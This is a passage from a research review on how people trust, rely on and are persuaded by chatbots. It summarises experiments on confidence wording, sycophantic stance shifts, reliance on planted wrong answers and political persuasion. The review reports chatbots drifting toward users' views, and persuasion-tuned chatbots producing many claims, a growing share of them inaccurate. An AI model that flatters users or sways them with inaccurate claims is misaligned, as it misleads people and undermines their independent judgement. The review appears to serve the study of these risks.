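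Stating a model's confidence as a percentage is more precise than using a phrase, but it can pass the model's overconfidence on to the user. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer became about 11 percentage points more confident in their own. Those who also saw the model's stated confidence became 16 points more confident. Their accuracy rose less, by 6 and 7.5 points respectively. Kumaran's results in the previous section showed that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

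Confident wording can discourage people from looking for errors even when it does not increase their trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI's moral judgement with its reasoning. The researchers put an error into the reasoning in most cases and randomly made the wording hedged, neutral or confident. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about 39%. For example, if 50% of readers would report an error after neutral wording, about 38% would after confident wording. Confident wording had no significant effect on people's agreement with the judgement or their trust in the system.

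Park and colleagues found that omissions were the hardest errors to notice. When the reasoning left out an important step, 39% of people reported an error, compared with 69% when it contradicted itself and 66% when it included an invented detail. Even when there was no error, 16% reported one. The results come from moral judgements about pictures, but they suggest why people can find it hard to notice slant caused by what a summary leaves out.

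People who are looking for problems also rely on surface features. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people marked doubtful passages in AI-written text. Very specific details often made them suspicious, as did vague statements.

### Flattery and a changing stance

Flattery from a chatbot can make people suspicious, but they may not notice when it agrees with them without flattering them. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two kept to their position, and two gradually moved toward the user's. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other was neutral in tone.

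People became sceptical and found the conversation less genuine when a chatbot both changed its stance and complimented them. If it changed its stance in a neutral tone, they noticed the change less and often considered the chatbot more authentic. The university's article doesn't give the size of these effects. The conversations were about self-driving cars, and people may be quicker to notice a change of stance on a subject they care about more.

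If the result holds more widely, it complicates efforts to reduce sycophancy. A developer who removes only the compliments would remove what puts users on their guard. The chatbot might still tell users what they want to hear, and they might trust it more.

### Known, suspected and hidden AI authorship

Readers often can't tell whether AI wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed summaries of machine-learning papers to 69 people with a background in the field. People had written some of the summaries, AI had edited others, and AI had written the rest from scratch. About half of the participants had to guess which kind they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98 (36%), when chance would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 summaries that AI had written from scratch.

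The researchers told the other participants how each summary was produced. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, these participants gave the human summaries an estimated 0.78 and the AI-edited ones 0.83, compared with 0.38 and 0.28 from the people who had to guess. Disclosure made almost no difference to trust in summaries written entirely by AI (0.54 and 0.51).

This conflicts with most earlier research on disclosure. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study in which people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI", and 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI lost others' trust. Perhaps the guessing task gave participants a reason to suspect every summary, and disclosure removed that suspicion from the human ones. The sample was also small, and the summaries came from a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B.

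The effects of hidden AI help are clearer. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, readers rated paragraphs written with AI help 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer on 100-point scales than the same writers' own paragraphs. They also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and thought them better educated and richer. The writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time.

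To test whether these impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs. The readers could keep the money or send some to the paragraph's author, who would receive three times the amount and could return some of it. They sent 1.56 pence more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones.

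Both effects were larger when AI had changed readers' impression of the writer more. When the impression had changed little, readers sent only 0.58 pence more, and the AI paragraph was no more persuasive than the human one. When it had changed a lot, readers sent 2.49 pence more, and the AI paragraph was 2.87 points more persuasive. This fits the idea that impressions of the writer drive trust and persuasion. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the difference may be due to the poor quality of those paragraphs.

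These results are also hard to attribute to style alone, because some of the AI models had only a number showing how far the writer agreed with a proposal and had to supply all the reasons themselves. When the models instead rewrote or improved a full paragraph, the average change in readers' impressions was about half as large. Better reasons may therefore explain part of the gain in persuasiveness. The influence on readers was still unintended, because nobody had told the models to be persuasive.

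### How large the effects are

The experiments used different scales, so the table below also gives each effect as a percentage of its scale's full range. The comparison is rough, because people use more of the range on some scales than on others.

| Change in presentation | What the researchers measured | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One citation instead of none (Ding and colleagues) | Trust in the answer, 1–10 | +0.37 | 4% |
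| Five citations instead of one (Ding and colleagues) | Trust in the answer, 1–10 | +0.07, not significant | 1% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers (Kim and colleagues) | Confidence in the AI's answer, 1–5 | −0.29 | 7% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers (Kim and colleagues) | Belief that the system is trustworthy, 1–5 | −0.04, not significant | 1% |
| Confident instead of neutral wording (Park and colleagues) | Trust in the system, 1–7 | 0.00, not significant | 0% |
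| Hidden AI help with writing (Röttger and colleagues) | Money sent to the writer, 0–20 pence | +1.56 | 8% |
| Hidden AI help with writing (Röttger and colleagues) | Change in the reader's opinion, 0–100 | +1.41 | 1% |

Length is missing from the table because Steyvers and colleagues tested it with Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than its size. They found strong evidence that readers had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones.

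Visual displays of uncertainty may also make little difference to trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays, which marked uncertainty on individual words, on relations within the text or on the whole answer. People's average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 in all four groups, with no significant differences. But people who saw uncertainty marked on individual words agreed with the model more often, and were more confident in their own answers, than those who saw it marked on relations.

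Several of these results come from old models. Kim and colleagues collected their chatbot answers in July 2023, Ding and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2024, and Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The effects of length, links and hedges depend mostly on readers, so they may not change much as models improve. Röttger and colleagues provide some support for this, since they used models from 2025 and ran the trust and persuasion tests in June 2026. The calibration gap is more likely to be out of date because it also depends on how often the model is right. If chatbots become more accurate while readers' confidence stays the same, readers will be less overconfident.

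## How often people follow a chatbot when it is wrong

People may be too confident in a chatbot's answer and still not act on it. To measure reliance directly, researchers often ask people a question, show them advice and let them answer again. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, a chatbot suggests 80, and the person changes the guess to 60, the weight given to the advice is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward another person's advice. They would generally be more accurate if they moved halfway.

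A high weight is not good in itself. Moving from 40 to 60 gives a weight of 0.5 whether the jar holds 80 coins or 40, but the move halves the error in the first case and spoils a perfect guess in the second.

Counting how often people take a chatbot's advice doesn't show whether they are telling right advice from wrong, because someone who accepts everything accepts both. A better test is to plant errors at random and compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. If they accept both equally often, they are not telling them apart.

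### Planted errors in reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three such experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved seven puzzles of a type that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

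In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half its answers were wrong.

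The 79.8% figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did so (14.3 ÷ 0.528). This is a large effect, but it also means that many people who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong on their own.

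The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third, with 450 people, paid some 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
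|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Time pressure did not reliably change how well people told right advice from wrong. Payment and feedback helped a great deal, though it is unclear from the experiment which of the two mattered. They also raised the share of puzzles people solved without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, people with payment and feedback solved 45.5%, 18.7 points below what they managed alone. People without payment and feedback dropped by 11.7 points. So people rejected more wrong advice when they had a reason to be careful, but it still lowered their accuracy, compared with working alone, by at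 least as much as it did for the other group.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the other 7.1%.

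People who adopt a chatbot's wrong answer may still have thought about it. Someone who first thought of 10 cents may have felt that the chatbot's agreement confirmed the answer. Following the chatbot may also have been sensible, because someone who solves fewer than half of these puzzles alone and expects ChatGPT to get nearly all of them right should usually accept its answer. The experiments contained far more planted errors than such a person had reason to expect. They are good evidence that people often miss a chatbot's errors, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where the error rate is different and many questions have no single right answer.

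### Inaccurate medical answers

People find it even harder to spot errors in subjects they know little about. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap, and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and the other 44% as low.

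They then chose 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each reply, and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people judged ten replies each without knowing the source. They also imagined being the patient and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to follow the advice.

| | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
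|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' replies | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only 8 percentage points less than the high-accuracy ones. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance.

Shekar and colleagues conclude that people overtrust inaccurate medical advice, but the answers they labelled "low accuracy" were not always wrong. For example, an answer that three physicians rated "maybe" and one rated "yes" was put in this group. The physicians also seem to have known that AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Six other physicians who rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers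 much lower. Some of the trust that looks misplaced may therefore have been reasonable.

The study also measured what people said they would do, and they had no illness of their own to worry about. A patient might seek a second opinion, or might be more eager to believe a reassuring answer. There is stronger evidence that people without medical training can barely tell whether doctors would consider a short, well-written answer accurate.

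### Aversion and appreciation

Before chatbots, a well-known line of research suggested that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict business students' performance from information in their applications. A statistical model did the same. Some participants first saw the results of 15 practice predictions made by the model, themselves or both, while others saw no results. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

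All participants would have done better, on average, by choosing the model. Among the 361 people in the first study, those who saw both their own and the model's practice results were wrong by an average of 27 percentile ranks, and the model by 23. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In later studies, which asked people to rank US states by number of airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as people did, but seeing its results still made them less likely to choose it.

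Confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen its results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to drivers who forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake.

Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They had 202 people estimate someone's weight from a photograph, then revise their estimates after seeing the same advice, 163 pounds. This figure was the average guess from an earlier study and only one pound too low. People told that it came from an algorithm moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those told that it came from other people. Advice attributed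 to an algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the popularity of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants had seen. Logg and colleagues point out that in the experiments on aversion, people who had not yet seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than their own predictions or another person's. People tend to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

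The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, perhaps because people tend to overrate their own judgement. For books, films and jokes, people have relied more on friends than on recommendation software. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that people are even more reluctant to rely on algorithms for high-risk decisions. The same person might therefore accept a chatbot's restaurant tip but reject its medical advice.

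Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposed explanation, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This does not fit the best-known evidence for aversion to algorithms, because people in those studies made predictions about business students and airline passengers rather than about themselves.

Chatbot users are often in the same position as people who have not yet seen the model fail. People can compare a statistical forecast with the true figure, but they usually have no such check on a chatbot's answer about history or a product. When Shaw and Nave told participants whether their answers were right, the participants kept using the chatbot, following more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. One reason may be that they could decide puzzle by puzzle whether to follow it, whereas the business-school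 participants had to choose one source for all ten predictions.

### Who is more likely to follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave surveyed participants on their trust in AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and gave them a two-minute reasoning test. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation (SD) higher had 4.36 times the odds of adopting the chatbot's wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. These odds were 54% lower for participants who scored one SD higher on enjoyment of thinking, and 63% lower for those who scored one SD higher on the reasoning test.

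By these odds, if an average person adopted the wrong answer 75% of the time, the more trusting person would do so about 93% of the time, the one who enjoys thinking more about 58% and the better reasoner about 53%. However, people completed the trust survey after the puzzles, so those who had just relied on the chatbot may have reported more trust because of it. The link between trust and adopting wrong answers may therefore be weaker than it looks.

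In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people who had no chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. They trusted AI less than the frequent users did and enjoyed thinking slightly more, but did no better on the reasoning test.

Ability seems to help people judge when to rely on advice, rather than making them sceptical of all advice. In the experiment on guessing weights, people who scored higher on a maths test relied more on the algorithm's advice, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). This is consistent with the results on puzzles, because the advice about weights was almost exactly right and the puzzle advice was often wrong.

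Expertise does not always help people use algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave it less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. There is less evidence about age and education, and the literature summary in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes their effects on trust as neutral or inconsistent.

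### Use, trust and checking in daily life

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Although 79% used chatbots at least weekly, only six people said they trusted them fully. About two thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination (a false but plausible statement by an LLM). When asked how such errors affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant loss.

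Some people in the last group first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey, so the survey probably caused part of the loss. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the users already knew about hallucinations. The general public may be less aware of them.

About 11% of participants said their trust depended on the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Another would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in unfamiliar areas, but relied heavily on it for everyday questions and purchases. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a slanted answer about a small purchase may get little scrutiny as a result.

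People also admit that they seldom check. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, including 27% in Germany.

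These figures are self-reported, so the true rate of checking may be lower. In one of the citation experiments in the previous section, people claimed to have read sources far more often than they clicked on them. But not every answer needs checking. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can see whether the result is good.

### Does trust grow with use?

About a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults use AI daily, according to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Most experiments observe people only once, but the paper's experiment followed 992 people for five days. Each day they spent 15–20 minutes talking to a chatbot about a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on a survey, and a third group's had no personal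 information.

In all three groups, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Perceived competence rose by 0.15 SD per session, usefulness by 0.12 and willingness to take advice by 0.08. These SDs exclude stable differences between people, so the same changes would be smaller in ordinary SDs.

The chatbot's replies may not have improved, since people rated them as equally appropriate throughout. But every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of answering the same survey questions day after day.

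After the first session, people who used either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people who used the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. That cannot explain the result for the chatbot with memory, which had no earlier sessions to draw on. The instructions for personalising replies may have changed its advice in some other way.

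After the last session, participants took a test of overreliance. The AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. Those with personalised chatbots accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. Participants took the test only once, so it does not show whether five days of use made them less critical.

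Trust can also fall with experience. One person Ryser and colleagues surveyed recalled believing "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly, and then gradually losing that trust. The difference may depend on whether users discover mistakes. The effects of bad relationship advice can take months to appear, if they appear at all, so five days of such conversations gave people few chances to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

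## How far chatbots can move political views when told to persuade

To measure how persuasive chatbots can be when told to persuade, researchers pick a position, tell a chatbot to argue for it, and pay people to talk with it. The results don't measure how much chatbots influence people in everyday use.

### Candidates in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told it to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. The conversations shifted views by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, the result that Vargiu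 and Nai compared with the effect of advertising. The shifts were larger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and when the chatbot discussed policies rather than personality.

Participants also said how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the opponent. It shows how many more of the first group chose that candidate, in percentage points.

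| Country | More liberal candidate | More conservative candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

These gaps combine the votes one chatbot won with the votes the other took away. Compared with what the same people said before the conversation, the gain was 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

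American voters may have moved least because they already knew so much about both candidates. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who studied the 2020 US election, found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. A further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes the subject as less polarised by party, and the chatbot's effect reached double digits on the 100-point scale.

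The effect on people's stated chance of voting was less consistent. American supporters of a candidate rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher after a chatbot argued for that candidate than after one argued for the opponent. At least half of them had already put it at 100%, which left little room for an increase. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant overall effect.

All these figures measure stated voting intentions, not actual votes. Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made some resist and led others to report the change they thought the researchers wanted.

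### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured how much different features of a chatbot add to its persuasiveness. Their 76,977 British participants talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average, people who talked with a chatbot moved 9.4 points further toward its position than a control group that had no such conversation.

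| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times more computation in the model's first stage of training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
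| Choosing each reply with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 0.3, not significant | 7.3 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The reward model was like those used in preference training, except that it predicted how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This method made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build an effective persuader without access to the largest models.

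When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive. Among commercial models, which each company trains differently, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably about the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. An update can evidently make a chatbot much more persuasive, whether or not the developer intends it.

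Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect than many people have feared since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have done it in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some cases their age, gender and party, but no method of tailoring added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for conversation either, which conflicts with the first two rows of the table, but its studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

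Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would shift views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Even so, a commentary in *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the chatbots in these experiments and in Lin and colleagues' as persuading people effectively, "although not extraordinarily".

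The participants were volunteers from an online panel, who may differ from the wider public. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made almost no difference, but it cannot correct for any greater willingness among the volunteers to discuss politics with a chatbot. The comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the size of any one effect, because all the methods were tested on the same kind of participant.

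### Why dense factual claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight styles of argument, and telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two methods that human campaigners use, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic questions and listening), did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could.

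The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight styles, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. At 0.30 points each, the 16.9 extra claims would add 5.1 points, most of the actual 6.5-point difference in persuasion.

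The results fit the view that new information moves most people a little in its direction, whatever they believed before. Some theories of political reasoning predict instead that people will reject facts that go against their side, so appeals to identity or emotion should work better.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) raise three possible reasons why a long series of claims could persuade, but could not tell which was correct. Each claim might add to the effect, or a longer series might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as Steyvers and colleagues' readers seemed to treat the length of an explanation as evidence that it was right. Which one is correct matters because someone weighing each claim might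 reject a weak one, while someone impressed by the number of claims would not.

Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots not to use any. This cut their persuasive effect by more than half, according to PsyPost. In Canada, for example, chatbots increased Poilievre's share of stated votes by 7.2 percentage points when they could use facts and by 2.5 points when they could not. But the researchers found no significant weakening of the effect on stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

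*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to supply facts on newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found that it made no overall difference to how persuasive they were. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage or about whether immigrants in the US illegally should pay the lower college fees that states offer their residents. GPT-5 raised the share of people who agreed with it by 20.4 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by 11.0 points when told to use facts. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Claude and Grok became slightly more persuasive with facts.

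Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Using named sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people's views moved. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest association. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action once the person has begun to agree, so this does not show that the suggestions changed anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues also suggest that forbidding a chatbot to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, might make it argue worse in general. Facts clearly help many chatbots persuade, but asking for more of them does not make every model more persuasive.

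### Why accuracy falls as persuasion rises

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, according to an LLM with web search that rated 466,769 claims. The researchers had checked a sample of the LLM's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. However, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate too.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to supply facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
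|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of errors rises faster than the error rate, because the chatbot also makes more claims. In an average conversation, about one of 5.6 claims (16%) was inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination, nearly seven of 22.5 claims (30%) were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When told to make up information, a large Llama model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more errors were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, probably because a model soon runs out of well-documented facts that support its side and then has to continue with details that its training text barely covered.

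In all three countries, Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest this may be because the models' knowledge is uneven. People who hear the case for a conservative candidate from a chatbot may therefore hear a less accurate one.

People are poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some preparation may help, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect.

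### Chatbots against advertisements and experts

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) notes that earlier comparisons of chatbots with human persuaders gave inconsistent results. More recent experiments favour the chatbots.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. On college fees for immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points. The video failed to play, so the researchers used the 5.9-point increase from an earlier experiment for comparison. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok was generally the least. A similar comparison in 2025, with an older version of Claude, found no significant difference between chatbots and human persuasion.

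People also spent longer with the chatbots than with the short videos. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant typed 68, which would take several minutes. The experiments show that a conversation persuades more than a short video, but not whether it persuades more per minute or whether a longer video would have been as persuasive.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots against much stronger human competition. Participants chatted by text with either a person or a chatbot that tried to win them over on a British policy issue. The chatbots ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included a randomly chosen group, a group found through an online tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and spent about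 eight paid hours preparing. The best persuaders in every group except the randomly chosen one won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

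In the coaching, the debaters practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to the chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the groups that talked to humans.

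The chatbots had a large advantage in speed and length. They sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers held a chatbot to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness.

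The contest was also held in text, which favored the chatbots. Debaters and canvassers usually speak, which is much faster than typing, and canvassers can see the other person's face. The result applies to text conversations between strangers, which are common enough to matter because political campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages each election cycle.

### How long the effect lasts

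About a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained a month later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained over the same period.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

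These follow-ups weaken the objection that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since someone who exaggerated a change of opinion to please them would probably not repeat the exaggeration months later. They also show that most of the effect of a single conversation fades well within a year, so a campaign would have to hold its conversations close to the election or repeat them.

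The strongest results also depend on many minutes of dense political argument, which people may not seek out unless a study pays them. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that the laboratory figures may not hold outside the laboratory.

### Signing petitions and giving money

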